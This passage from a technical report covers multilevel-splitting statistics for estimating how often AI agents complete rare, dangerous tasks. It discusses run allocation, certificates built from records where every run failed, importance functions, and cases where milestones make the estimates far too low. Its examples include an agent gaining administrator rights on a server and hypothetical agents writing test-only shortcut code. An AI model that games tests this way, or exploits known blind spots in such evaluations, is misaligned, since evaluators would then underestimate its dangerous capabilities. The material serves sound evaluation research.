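In the example every run takes one unit of effort, and the square roots of the odds are 1, 1, 1 and 35.3. The best division therefore puts about 104 runs in each easy stage and 3,687 in the last. This lowers the relative variance from 1.25 to 0.37, and the chance of a zero estimate from 45% to 5%. That variance is still ten times the value for equal steps. No division could lower it much further, since even putting all 4,000 runs in the last stage would leave 1,249/4,000 = 0.31 from that stage.

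If each run in the hard stage uses four times as much compute as a run in an easy stage, perhaps because most hard-stage runs continue to the time limit, the rule halves the number of hard-stage runs relative to the easy stages. The hard stage's total compute still doubles relative to that of the easy stages.

Lagnoux derives the same rule for fixed splitting. Here that means starting 104 runs, then making two copies of each state saved at the first and second milestones and about 71 copies of each state saved at the third. So the number of runs should rise before a hard stage and fall after it, instead of staying steady as it did with equal stages.

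Shortle and Chen (2008), in *A Preliminary Study of Optimal Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, give a simpler version for fixed effort, with nₖ proportional to 1/√(pₖcₖ). It leaves out the factor 1 − pₖ, which is close to 1 in hard stages. In the example, it gives almost the same variance, 0.371 instead of 0.368. But it wastes runs on milestones that the agent nearly always passes. Relative to a hard step, it assigns ten times as many runs as the full rule to a step with a 99% success rate.

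They also work out how to divide runs between two systems to find out which has the higher success probability. If each system has two equally hard stages, its number of runs should be proportional to γ^(3/4), where γ is its success probability. For two agents with success probabilities of 1/100 and 1/10,000, the better agent should get about 32 times as many runs. This split minimises the variance of the difference between the two estimates, but at best it halves the variance that equal numbers of runs would give. It also leaves a poor estimate for the weaker agent, so it doesn't suit an evaluator who needs both probabilities.

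### Where another milestone helps

The formula for the smallest variance adds up one term per stage before squaring, so an evaluator can judge a new milestone from the stage it would divide alone. When every run costs one unit, dividing a stage into two equally hard ones replaces its term, √((1 − p)/p), with 2√((1 − √p)/√p). This lowers the variance only if p is below 1/9, the same cutoff as for equal stages.

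In the example the last step is far below that threshold and the others are far above it. The table gives the relative variance for several sets of milestones, all with γ = 1/10,000 and 4,000 runs.

| Success rates of the stages | Equal division | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.0008 | 1.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.71, 0.71, 0.0008 | 1.56 | 0.37 |
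| 0.125, 0.0008 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.028, 0.028 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.093, 0.093, 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| 0.125, 0.028, 0.028 | 0.057 | 0.052 |

One extra milestone in the middle of the hard step lowers the variance from 0.37 to 0.054. Even with the runs divided equally, the variance is 0.090, so adding that milestone helps more than dividing the runs perfectly without it. An extra milestone in one of the easy steps doesn't lower the variance by itself, and lowers it by less than 1% if it also halves the cost of a run in each new stage. Removing two of the easy milestones reduces the five stages to the three in the last row and lowers the variance slightly.

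The new milestone doesn't have to be in exactly the right place. If it divides the hard step into success rates of 0.2 and 0.004, the square-root rule gives a variance of 0.11. Even a milestone that half the runs in the hard stage reach lowers the variance to 0.21, because it doubles the success rate of the rest of the step.

But some bottlenecks have no partial progress to score, such as having to guess a password at the first attempt. If 8 runs in 10,000 guess correctly and nothing distinguishes those runs beforehand, the hard step still contributes 0.31 even if the evaluator gives it the whole budget. A bottleneck made up of many small pieces of work, such as finding and then exploiting a flaw in a program, leaves more room for a milestone.

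### Finding the bottleneck with a pilot

A pilot can supply the rough values of pₖ that the square-root rule needs. With 100 runs per stage, the pilot would use a tenth of the budget in the example. About half the runs would pass each of the easy steps, but in 92% of such pilots none would pass the last step. If we then estimated the last pass probability as zero, the odds against passing would be infinite, and the rule would put every run in the last stage.

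A simple remedy is to add one success and one failure to each count, which gives the posterior mean under a uniform prior. The estimate for the last stage is then 1/102, about twelve times too high. Dividing the runs according to this estimate still gives a relative variance of 0.42, only 13% above the minimum. An error by a factor of ten in either direction raises the variance by only about 11%, because taking the square root shrinks the error and the last stage gets most of the runs anyway. The pilot runs therefore only need to show which stage is the bottleneck and roughly how hard it is.

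As before, the estimate stays unbiased if it leaves out the pilot runs. The proof requires only that the evaluator set nₖ before stage k begins. An evaluator may therefore use the results of the first three stages to decide how many runs to start in the fourth, but may not add runs to the fourth because none have succeeded yet.

Wadman, Crommelin and Frank (2014), in *A Separated Splitting Technique for Disconnected Rare Event Sets*, set the levels using a small pilot splitting experiment with about 20 evenly spaced levels. They assume that the log of the success probability changes linearly between neighbouring levels, and place the final levels so that each stage has a success rate of about 0.2. This merges stages with success rates near one and divides those with rates near zero.

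Levels based on milestones can be merged but not divided. Interpolation might put a level at a score of 3.5, but a score that only counts milestones never takes that value. Adaptive levels have the same problem, because about 999 of every 1,000 runs that reach the third milestone end with a score of exactly 3.

### Running a stage until it succeeds

Another way to deal with a hard stage is to continue it until enough runs get through. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, does this for a wireless network that has to recover from a long delay within five seconds. The levels stand for events that matter to an engineer:

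- the delay reaches a tenth of its critical value
- it reaches the critical value
- it stays there for half the recovery time
- it stays there for the whole recovery time

López keeps these levels even though the conditional probabilities may differ greatly, because they show where the network is vulnerable. Each stage continues until it reaches both a target number of successes and a target number of attempts, unless the total budget runs out first. The budget equals about 4,167 complete runs, so the smallest nonzero estimate plain repetition can give is 2.4 in 10,000. The splitting estimates extend several orders of magnitude lower.

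This procedure has two drawbacks. Stopping when the results are good enough introduces a bias, which López describes as minor if the targets are large. A target number of successes also makes the number of runs proportional to 1/pₖ instead of to the square root of the odds. In the four-milestone example, that would put about six runs in each easy stage and almost all the rest in the last. The relative variance would be about 1.1, nearly as bad as with equal division, because six runs are too few to measure even an easy step. The target for attempts prevents the easy stages from getting so few runs.

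Amrein and Künsch (2011) had earlier proposed fixing the number of successes in every stage, which *Particle filters* (2013) describes as controlling precision instead of computational effort. If a stage takes N runs to produce r successes, the unbiased estimate of its success rate is (r − 1)/(N − 1). The plain proportion r/N is too high on average, because the stage always stops on a success. Wadman and colleagues give Amrein and Künsch's bound for equally good entrance states:

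relative variance ≤ (r₁ − 1)/(r₁ − 2) × … × (rₘ − 1)/(rₘ − 2) − 1

With 100 successes in each of four stages, this is 0.041 however hard the stages are. No stage can end without a success, so the estimate is never zero. But nobody knows in advance how many runs the experiment will take. In the example, 100 successes per stage would take about 125,600 runs on average, 125,000 of them in the last stage.

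Stopping after a few successes is a poor compromise. Three successes in the last stage would take 3,750 runs on average, and that stage would then contribute about 1 to the relative variance, compared with 0.33 for a fixed 3,750 runs. The difference comes from lucky experiments. If the third success happens to come on run 500, the stage stops there with an estimate of 2/499, five times too high.

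### When every run fails

A dangerous task may be so hard that the agent never passes any milestone, even from prepared starting states. The product of the observed success rates is then zero, and the evaluator learns little from it, but the failures still limit how large the true success rates can be. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a clean sheet, and in October 2026 they worked out what an evaluator can certify from it.

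They want an upper bound on the chance that an agent completes the task within B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. This chance differs from γ because an agent may try again after failing. In their model, the milestones come in a fixed order and are grouped into checkpoint segments. An agent that fails returns to the start of its current segment but keeps its completed segments.

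At one extreme, the whole task is a single segment and any failure sends the agent back to the start, so completing four milestones takes four successes in a row. This sequence can start at any of the first B − 3 attempts, and from each it occurs with probability at most p₁p₂p₃p₄, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)p₁p₂p₃p₄. At the other extreme, each milestone is its own segment and the agent never loses progress. The four successes can then fall on any four of the B attempts, so the factor B − 3 in the bound becomes B(B − 1)(B − 2)(B − 3)/24.

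They apply the model to a record from Phuong and colleagues, who gave two language models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, a task called "Implement paper". Each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. For success rates p₁ to p₄, the probability of such a record is the product of the four terms (1 − pₖ)¹⁰. At 97.5% confidence, the evaluator can exclude any set of rates that makes this probability smaller than 1/40. Among the remaining sets, p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four rates are 0.088, and it is then about 1 in 16,600. Forty failed runs of the whole task would exclude only success probabilities above 0.088, so the milestones lower the bound by a factor of about 1,460.

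The number of attempts the record covers depends on how much progress a failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can certify that the chance of completion is at most 1% over 169 attempts if a failure resets everything. A computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, they can certify only 10 attempts, since eleven attempts already allow 330 ways to choose the four successful ones. The gap widens with more attempts. To certify a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures with a full reset and 16 million if progress is kept.

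These certificates depend on strong assumptions. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and each pₖ must be an upper bound on its chance of passing milestone k, whatever has happened before. A hidden common cause would break the second condition. Suppose the agent passes both milestones of a task if it thinks of the right tool, which it does one time in ten, and otherwise fails both. Tests from fresh starts would show a success rate of 1/10 at each milestone, and multiplying these rates would give 1/100 for the pair, but the true chance is 1/10. The assumption about prepared states also remains untested, and Højmark and colleagues found that milestone estimates can be too low.

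A segment of ℓ milestones, each with success rate p, takes about 1/p^ℓ attempts to complete. If p is 0.01, that is 100 attempts for a single milestone and a million for three. An agent with 10,000 attempts will almost certainly complete the first segment and very probably not the second. In their main theoretical result, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the success rates become small and the budget large, the clean sheet with the fewest tests divides them equally among the milestones of hard segments, meaning those the agent is unlikely to complete within the budget. The share for milestones in easily completed segments shrinks to zero. If a segment takes about as many attempts as the budget allows, its milestones need some tests, but fewer than those in hard segments.

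Dividing the tests equally among the milestones is optimal at every budget if the agent keeps all its progress. With resets, the optimal division can be slightly unequal. For two milestones, three attempts and success rates around 0.1, the first milestone should get 48.65% of the tests, because a failure there leaves time for another try and a failure at the second milestone doesn't.

The square-root rule would divide the tests equally only if all the milestones were equally hard and equally expensive. It takes the success rates as known and reduces the random error they cause. A clean sheet contains no evidence that one milestone is harder than another, and the certificate has to hold for the worst success rates that the record allows. For small pₖ and 97.5% confidence, those are the rates with n₁p₁ + … + n₄p₄ equal to ln 40. Their product is largest when every nₖpₖ is the same, which gives

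(ln 40/4)⁴/(n₁n₂n₃n₄)

This bound is lowest when the product of the nₖ is largest, which for a fixed total happens when the nₖ are all equal.

Neither rule works well for both purposes. With 4,000 tests, the square-root rule's division from the earlier example, 104 in each of the first three stages and 3,687 in the last, would give a bound about 240 times as high as equal division if every test failed. For estimating γ in that example, equal division gives 3.4 times the variance of the square-root rule. The certificate is valid only if the evaluator fixes the rule for choosing the tests, including how to divide them among the stages, before seeing any results.

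## The best importance function is the chance of success from each state

The calculations so far have assumed that all entrance states of a level have the same chance of success, but in practice their chances differ. In the server task, one run may log in to an account that can read the administrator's scripts, while another gets a guest account that can do almost nothing. Both have a score of 1, so the simulation copies them equally often. The importance function determines which states share a level, and an estimate can be very poor if those states have very different chances of success.

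### When there is something to choose

If the whole state is a single number x, such as the length of a queue that grows by one customer at a time, any increasing function of x works equally well as the importance function. Every run that reaches level 5 is in the same state, x = 5, so all these functions produce the same entrance states. Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese point out that q(x) is one of them, because it equals γ divided by the chance that a complete run reaches x and so always rises with x. The evaluator only has to decide where to put the levels.

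This changes when the state has two dimensions. Suppose a run succeeds when its first coordinate reaches L, and the evaluator puts a level where that coordinate is L/2. Runs can cross this line at any value of the second coordinate. Garvels and colleagues sketch a case in which most runs cross in a region where success is very unlikely, and a few cross where it is much more likely. Most of the copies then start in the region where success is very unlikely. A curved level that is harder to reach in that region would use the same runs better. An agent's state includes every file and every line of its context, so there are countless ways to draw levels through it.

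### What uneven entrance states cost

Garvels and Kroese calculated the effect for the second of two stages. Let p(x) be the chance that a run from state x reaches the next level, and let p and V be the mean and variance of p(x) over the entrance states. The evaluator starts c runs from each of R saved states.

The success rate of these Rc runs varies for two reasons. Runs from the same state succeed or fail at random, with variance p(x)(1 − p(x)). The average of this over the entrance states is p(1 − p) − V, so it contributes (p(1 − p) − V)/(Rc). The saved states are also a random sample, which contributes V/R. Together,

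variance of the success rate = [p(1 − p) + (c − 1)V]/(Rc)

For a given p, the importance function affects only V. Making more copies reduces the first part of the formula to almost zero, but the second part never falls below about V/R.

Suppose that one login in ten gets a good account, from which the agent has a 41% chance of gaining administrator rights, and that the other nine give it a 1% chance. The average is still 5%, and V is 0.0144. With 50 saved logins and 20 copies of each, the second success rate has a relative error of 36%, compared with 14% if every login had a 5% chance. Unlimited copies would reduce the error only to 34%, because the evaluator expects five good accounts among the 50 but could easily have three or eight.

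For two stages, Garvels and colleagues therefore give the rule that the importance function should make the chance of reaching the next level the same from every state in which a run can enter the current one. V is then zero. They extend the rule to any number of stages by induction, because once the earlier levels satisfy it, placing the last intermediate level is again a two-stage problem. The rule also makes the stages independent, so the earlier formulas for independent stages describe how splitting performs with an ideal importance function.

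### Why q satisfies the rule

Use q itself as the importance function, with levels c₁ < c₂ < … < cₘ = 1, and suppose for now that runs never jump past a level. Every entrance state of level k then has a success probability of exactly cₖ. A run that starts from an entrance state of level k − 1 has to reach level k before it can succeed, so

cₖ₋₁ = (chance of reaching level k) × cₖ

The chance of reaching level k is therefore cₖ₋₁/cₖ from every entrance state, as the rule requires. Any increasing function of q works equally well, because it produces the same levels with different numerical values.

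The converse also holds. If the chance of reaching each further level is the same from all entrance states, then so is the product of these chances, which is q. An importance function that satisfies the rule must therefore keep q constant over the entrance states of each level, but it can take any values between levels.

The logarithm of q is convenient because it spaces the levels evenly. With m equally hard stages and success rate p = γ^(1/m), level k belongs at q = γ/pᵏ. For γ = 1/10,000 and four stages, the levels are at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The function

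h(x) = ln(q(x)/γ)/|ln p|

is 0 at the start and 1, 2, 3 and 4 at these levels. Garvels and colleagues use this form with their preferred p = e⁻², so they divide by 2. An evaluator who instead spaced the levels evenly in q, at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, would leave almost all the difficulty in the first stage, with a success rate of 1 in 2,500.

An agent's chance of success, q, also depends on its remaining token or time budget, so a good importance function should rank a session with an hour left above an otherwise identical one with a minute left.

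### When runs jump past levels

L'Ecuyer and colleagues call it optimistic to assume that runs enter each level exactly at its value of q, and say this rarely holds in practice. An agent that finds a password in a log file may go from q = 0.001 to q = 0.4 in one step, past the levels at 0.01 and 0.1. Runs then enter the same level with different chances of success, even though the importance function is q.

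Jumps also make the stages unequal. The chance that a complete run reaches a level is γ divided by the mean of q over the level's entrance states. For γ = 1/10,000 and a level at q = 0.01, the chance is 0.01 without jumps. If jumps put half of the entrance states at q = 0.1, the mean rises to 0.055 and the chance falls to 0.0018. The evaluator then has to adjust the levels, for example with a pilot.

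No importance function can remove all of this variation. If chance decides at login whether a run gets a good account, nothing distinguishes the lucky runs beforehand. But if some runs get better accounts because they first read the server's documentation, a finer importance function could let the splitting algorithm copy those runs before they log in.

In *Optimal potential functions for the interacting particle system method*, Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues (2018) study a related method that pauses all runs at checkpoints a fixed number of steps apart and copies them in proportion to a weight. For an agent, the checkpoints could come after every ten actions. They prove that a state's best total weight is the root mean square of q at the next checkpoint, given the present state, so even in theory q itself isn't the best function for this method.

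Suppose two states both have q = 0.1. In the first, q will still be 0.1 at the next checkpoint, so the weight is 0.1. In the second, the next few actions determine whether the agent succeeds, so q at the next checkpoint will be 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The second state's weight is √0.1, or about 0.32, so it should get about three times as many copies. As with the square-root rule for dividing runs among stages, more runs should go where the outcome varies more.

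### The variance with any number of stages

Let CVₖ² be the entrance-state variation of level k, which is the variance of q(x) over its entrance states divided by the square of the mean. For fixed effort with n runs per stage and randomly drawn starting states,

relative variance ≈ (1/n) × [((1 + CV₁²)/p₁ − 1) + … + ((1 + CVₘ²)/pₘ − 1)]

CVₘ² is zero, because every state at the last level is a success. If the other levels have no variation either, each term becomes (1 − pₖ)/pₖ, the odds against passing the stage, as before.

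The derivation uses Mₖ from the proof of unbiasedness. Mₖ is the product of the first k success rates, multiplied by the average of q over the entrance states of level k. The expected change of M in each stage is zero whatever happened earlier, so the changes in different stages are uncorrelated and their variances add.

As in that proof, each of the n runs in stage k contributes q of the state in which it enters level k, or 0 if it doesn't reach level k. Let q̄ₖ be the mean of q over the entrance states of level k. The contribution has mean pₖq̄ₖ and mean square pₖq̄ₖ²(1 + CVₖ²). Dividing the mean square by the square of the mean and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of (1 + CVₖ²)/pₖ − 1 for one run, and averaging over n runs divides this by n. When n is large, the earlier success rates and the mix of starting states are close to their averages, so adding up the stages' relative variances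 gives the formula. Cérou, LeGland and colleagues (2005) proved it as a central limit theorem in *Limit Theorems for the Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, so the estimate's distribution also approaches a normal distribution as n grows.

With two stages the formula should agree with the direct calculation. For n randomly drawn starting states, Garvels and Kroese find that the second success rate has variance p₂(1 − p₂)/n + (n − 1)V/(nR). The number of saved states R is about np₁, and V/p₂² is CV₁². Dividing by p₂² therefore gives (1 − p₂)/(np₂) + CV₁²/(np₁) for large n. Adding (1 − p₁)/(np₁) for the first stage gives

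(1/n) × [(1 + CV₁²)/p₁ − 1 + 1/p₂ − 1]

which is the general formula for m = 2.

The variation at level k adds CVₖ²/(npₖ) to the squared relative error, which is CVₖ² divided by the expected number of saved states. Only more runs in stage k, which produces these states, can reduce this term. In the server task with good and poor accounts, CV₁² is 0.0144/0.05² = 5.76. If all administrator sessions are equally good, the three stages contribute 134, 19 and 24, compared with 19, 19 and 24 for identical logins. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error is 42% instead of 25%. If the square-root rule used these contributions instead of the odds, it would put about 1,670 runs in the first stage, 630 in the second and 700 in the third, and the error would fall to 38%.

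Two importance functions can give the same conditional probabilities but very different variances. With four stages, each with conditional probability 1/10, and no variation in q between entrance states, the relative variance is 36/n. If an early decision settles whether a run will succeed, but the importance function measures something unrelated to that decision, every entrance state has q = 0 or q = 1. The stages then contribute 9,999, then 999, 99 and 9, for a relative variance of 11,106/n. Running n complete runs without splitting gives 9,999/n, so splitting increases the variance and uses more computation.

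Uneven entrance states also change the earlier advice about close levels. Even if almost every run passes a level, drawing all n starting states again at random adds about CVₖ²/n to the relative variance. If γ is 1/10,000 and CVₖ² is 1 at every intermediate level, the relative variance is 45/n with six equal stages, 69/n with fifty and 218/n with two hundred. The evaluator can avoid this increase by letting the runs that reach a level continue and replacing only the others with copies. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (Cérou, Martel and Rousset, 2022) gives the variance for this design. The variation at level k then contributes (1/pₖ − pₖ)CVₖ² instead of CVₖ²/pₖ, and the relative variances fall to 44/n, 28/n and 28/n.

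### The best and worst cases for adaptive levels

As the levels get closer together, this last design approaches adaptive multilevel splitting that discards one run at a time. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018) proved a central limit theorem for that algorithm in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*. The theorem covers the version people use in practice, which copies surviving runs instead of drawing new independent runs above each level. It assumes that the state and the importance function change continuously, so it can only be a guide for agents that act in discrete steps.

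Let P(t) be the chance that a complete run reaches score t, and let Varₜ(q) be the variance of q over the states in which runs first reach it. For large n, the variance of the estimate is σ²/n, where

σ² = γ²|ln γ| − 2∫ Varₜ(q) P(t) dP(t)

and the integral runs over the scores from the start to success. The minus sign makes it look as if variation between entrance states were helpful. But P(t) falls from 1 to γ as the score rises, so dP(t) is negative and the whole second term is positive or zero.

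A change of variable makes this easier to read. The mean of q at score t is γ/P(t), so Varₜ(q) = CVₜ²γ²/P(t)². Also, −dP(t)/P(t) is the change in |ln P(t)|. Substituting both gives

σ² = γ² × ∫ (1 + 2CVₜ²) d|ln P(t)|, with |ln P(t)| going from 0 to |ln γ|

Each part of the task that reduces the chance of getting that far by a factor of e therefore adds 1 + 2CVₜ² to n times the relative variance. The 2 comes from the term for close levels, since 1/p − p equals (1 + p)(1 − p)/p, and 1 + p approaches 2 as p approaches 1.

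The smallest possible variance is γ²|ln γ|, which the algorithm attains when the importance function is an increasing function of q and CVₜ² is zero throughout. For γ = 10⁻⁴ this is 9.2 × 10⁻⁸. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) proves that the idealised algorithm has the same variance for any fixed number of discarded runs per step.

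For the worst case, note that q lies between 0 and 1 and has mean γ/P(t). Its variance is largest if it takes only the values 0 and 1, which makes CVₜ² equal to P(t)/γ − 1. The integral then gives

σ² = 2γ(1 − γ) − γ²|ln γ|

so σ² is never more than 2γ(1 − γ), or about 2 × 10⁻⁴ for γ = 10⁻⁴. This bound is twice the variance of plain repetition with n complete runs. About half of the variance comes from the number of runs that happen to be on course for success at the outset. The other half comes from the copying, which by chance multiplies some of these runs more than others.

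With n = 1,000 and γ = 10⁻⁴, the relative error ranges from 10% in the best case to 447% in the worst. Cérou and colleagues show in the same 2018 paper that the algorithm makes about n|ln γ| replacements whatever the importance function is, or about 9,200 here. If each replacement took as much computation as a complete run, the worst-case variance would be about 20 times that of plain repetition with the same total computation. Importance sampling, the main alternative to splitting, changes the probabilities in the simulation to make the rare event more common, and corrects for this afterwards. Cérou and colleagues add that it can do even worse, because its variance may be infinite.

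*Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) shows the effect of a poor importance function in simulated systems with two degrees of freedom. Near a phase transition, the variance peaked and the estimates could converge much more slowly than the central limit theorem predicts. Both problems disappeared when q was the importance function.

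### Why an approximation can be enough

Using the best importance function, q, would require already knowing γ, the probability being estimated, because γ is the value of q at the start. L'Ecuyer and colleagues remark that someone who knew q everywhere would not need the simulation. For continuous processes, finding q usually means solving a partial differential equation, which is much harder than estimating γ alone. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) describes q as effectively the outcome of the splitting simulation and as intractable to compute for systems with many dimensions.

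But an evaluator can get much of the benefit from a rough estimate of q. Errors in it don't bias the estimate of γ. Errors in scale don't matter, because adaptive splitting uses only the ranking of states, and a function that overestimates q by a factor of ten everywhere still ranks them correctly. Errors do harm when they give the same score to states with different success probabilities.

Suppose that, among states with the same score, ln q has a normal distribution with standard deviation ln 2, so about two-thirds of the true values are within a factor of two of the median. CV² is then e^((ln 2)²) − 1, or 0.62, and the variance of adaptive splitting is 2.2 times the minimum. If the typical error is a factor of three, CV² is 2.3 and the variance is 5.7 times the minimum. For γ = 1/10,000, plain repetition would still need about 19 times as many runs for the same accuracy, even if every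 replacement took as much computation as a complete run. With a typical error of a factor of ten, CV² could reach 200, and most or all of the advantage would be gone. An importance function therefore has to be roughly right about q, but not precise. In simulations of two queues in series, Garvels and colleagues found that using even an estimated q as the importance function was far more efficient than using the natural choice.

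The function can also be badly wrong about states that hardly matter. Cérou and colleagues (2022) study processes with weak random noise, in which nearly all successful runs follow a similar route. As the noise, and with it γ, goes to zero, a bad importance function can make the relative variance grow exponentially. They prove that this doesn't happen if, at every level, the state that is easiest to reach from the start is also the one from which success is easiest. This condition is much weaker than ranking all states by q.

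When the condition fails, most runs may enter a level in states that are easy to reach but have almost no chance of success. A few runs enter in states with a much higher chance, and these runs account for most of the variance. The theorem assumes enough runs for these rare states to appear regularly. In a small experiment they may not appear at all, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

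## What a misleading importance function does, and how to detect it

A splitting estimate is right on average whatever the importance function, but an evaluator may be able to run only one experiment. If the function gives the same score to states with very different chances of success, most experiments can produce an estimate that is far too low, with a misleadingly small error bar.

### Levels have to follow the route to success

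As the previous section described, most runs may enter a level in states with almost no chance of success, while most successful runs pass through it in other states. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*, conclude that for splitting to be efficient, the most likely path to each intermediate level must match the most likely path to final success.

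Entrance-state variation puts a number on the mismatch. Let π(x) be the share of state x among all the entrance states of a level, and π\*(x) its share among the entrance states of runs that go on to succeed. If q̄ is the mean of q over the level, Bayes' rule gives π\*(x) = π(x)q(x)/q̄, and so

1 + CV² = Σ π(x)(q(x)/q̄)² = Σ π\*(x)²/π(x)

If the two distributions are the same, the sum is 1 and CV² is zero. If 90% of successes come through states that make up 1% of entrances, the sum is at least 0.9²/0.01 = 81.

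Glasserman and colleagues show in their first theorem that, as success becomes rarer in a two-stage problem, this sum grows without limit if π(x) tends to zero for some state x while π\*(x) stays above a fixed positive value. The loss of efficiency compared with a good level then also grows without limit.

States that contribute little to γ can do the same damage. Suppose γ is 10⁻²⁰ and a run reaches the intermediate level with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so q̄ is also 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose also that a run enters the level in state x with probability 10⁻¹⁸ and succeeds from there with probability 10⁻⁴. This route has probability 10⁻²², only 1% of γ. But q(x)/q̄ is a million, so x adds 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 to the sum.

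A similar condition applies with many levels. Suppose the levels are equally hard, a run gets a fraction α of the way with probability about γ^α, and successful runs usually pass near some state x at that level. The condition is that the probability of a run entering the level near x must also be about γ^α. If it is γ^a with a larger than α, the sum grows like γ^(α − a). For γ = 10⁻⁸, α = 1/2 and a = 3/4, this is a factor of 100, and the factor increases as γ falls.

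The second theorem describes the estimates an evaluator is likely to get. Suppose few runs pass through a set B of entrance states, but a share b of the successful runs do. Suppose also that the experiment is large, but the expected number of entrances through B is still close to zero. Then almost every experiment has no entrance through B, and the average estimate in those experiments is about (1 − b)γ. The remaining experiments give estimates high enough to bring the overall average back to γ. The estimator is therefore unbiased, but its estimate is too low in most experiments, which Glasserman and colleagues call apparent bias. If b is close to 1, nearly all the estimates are too low by a large factor.

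### Two queues in series

The standard example is a network with two servers, where customers queue for the first, then for the second, and then leave. A run succeeds if the second queue reaches some length ℓ before the network empties. The natural importance function counts the customers in the second queue, because success depends on nothing else.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues explain why splitting with this function copies the wrong states. The second queue grows only when a customer moves from the first, so every run enters a new level just after its first queue has become shorter. Copying at each level therefore fills the simulation with runs that have short first queues.

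If the first server is the slower one, these runs almost never succeed. The second server works faster than customers normally reach it, so a short first queue will usually run out before the second has filled up. In most successful runs, the first queue grows very long and then drains into the second. While the first queue is growing, the second may be almost empty, so the natural function gives the run a low score and the simulation doesn't copy it. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that the variance can then be larger than without splitting. A good function for this network has to rise with the length of both queues.

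Garvels and colleagues compared the natural function with one based on exact values of q in nine versions of this network. Their error estimates imply that the natural function needed between about 30 and 9,000 times as much computing time for the same accuracy.

Those error estimates are suspect. In one version, with a target queue length of 100, the natural function gave a probability of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ with a relative error of 10%, while the function based on q gave 7.2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ with an error of 3%. When the target length was reduced to 75, which should make the problem easier, the natural function's estimated error was 35%. Most likely, the experiment with the longer queue missed rare runs that account for much of the variance, so its estimates of both the probability and the error were too low.

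Glasserman and colleagues saw much larger discrepancies in their two-queue simulations, each of which ran for 16 hours and simulated about 12 billion events. In one case, the first queue has to build up and then drain, and the levels did not follow that route. The estimates for the rarest events were orders of magnitude too low, and one was off by five orders of magnitude. In the other case, both queues build up together, which matched the levels, and the estimates were much better. Even so, the relative error grew with the number of levels, and the 99% confidence interval for the rarest event did not come close to the true value. They attribute this to states off the main route from which success is too likely. Levels that follow the most likely path are therefore necessary for efficiency, but not sufficient.

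L'Ecuyer and colleagues tested an easier case, in which the first server is twice as fast as the second and success means 30 customers in the second queue. The success probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. They compared three importance functions:

- the number of customers in the second queue
- a function based on the smallest number of arrivals and transfers that would still be needed to fill the second queue
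- the total number of customers in both queues, adjusted so that it reaches its maximum exactly when the second queue is full

Without splitting, the variance per run was 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. With the second importance function, it was 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 12 million times smaller. The third function was slightly better than the second, and the natural one was significantly worse than both.

Dividing 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ by γ² gives a relative variance of about 65/n. Ten equally hard stages with no entrance-state variation would give 67/n, so if the experiment had about ten stages, as L'Ecuyer and colleagues' theory recommends, the second function was close to ideal. Counting the remaining steps can therefore be enough when no detour is needed.

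### A shortcut to a milestone

Agents can also reach a milestone in ways that make later success unlikely, and evaluators have seen such poor entrance states in a real task. Consider a made-up programming task with a milestone, "the basic tests pass", that 1% of runs reach. Of the runs that reach it, 99% took a shortcut, such as writing code that handles only the cases in the tests. They go on to complete the task with probability 0.001. The other 1% did careful work and succeed with probability 0.9. The success probability is

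γ = 0.01 × (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 1/10,000

and about 90% of it comes from careful runs.

An evaluator uses the milestone as the only intermediate level, with 5,000 runs in each stage. About 50 runs will reach the milestone, but the expected number of careful runs among them is only 0.5. The chance that none of them are careful is 0.9999^5,000, or 61%. In that case, all the saved states come from runs that took the shortcut, about 5 of the 5,000 second-stage runs succeed, and the estimate is about 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low.

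If exactly one careful run reaches the milestone, which happens in 30% of experiments, the second stage makes about 100 copies of it and about 90 of them succeed. The estimate is then about 19 in 100,000. With two careful runs (8% of experiments) it is about 37 in 100,000, and in the remaining 1% or so it is higher. Across all experiments, the estimates average to the right answer, 10 in 100,000, because the estimator is unbiased, but hardly any experiment gives an answer close to it.

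The formula from the previous section gives CV² = 80 for this milestone and a relative error of 128%, compared with 100% for 10,000 complete runs without splitting. Making more copies in the second stage doesn't help, because the chance of missing every careful run depends only on the first stage. The best division of the 10,000 runs, with about 9,000 in the first stage, only reduces the relative error to 100%.

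The evaluator would probably not notice the problem. If 50 runs reach the milestone and 5 of the 5,000 second-stage runs succeed, an evaluator who treats the stages as independent would calculate a relative variance of 99/5,000 + 999/5,000 = 0.22, or a relative error of 47%. The evaluator would then report a probability of 1 in 100,000, plus or minus about half, when the true value is 19 standard errors away.

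This calculation goes wrong because it estimates the variance from the same 50 states that produced the estimate. The variance comes mainly from careful runs, so it can't be estimated from an experiment that contains none. A central limit theorem doesn't solve the problem, because it describes what happens when n is large enough for the important states to appear regularly. For adaptive splitting, Cérou and colleagues also prove that the mean squared error is at most 6/n for every n. With n = 5,000, this bound allows a typical error of 0.035, or 350 times γ.

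### When a hundred experiments supply most of the average

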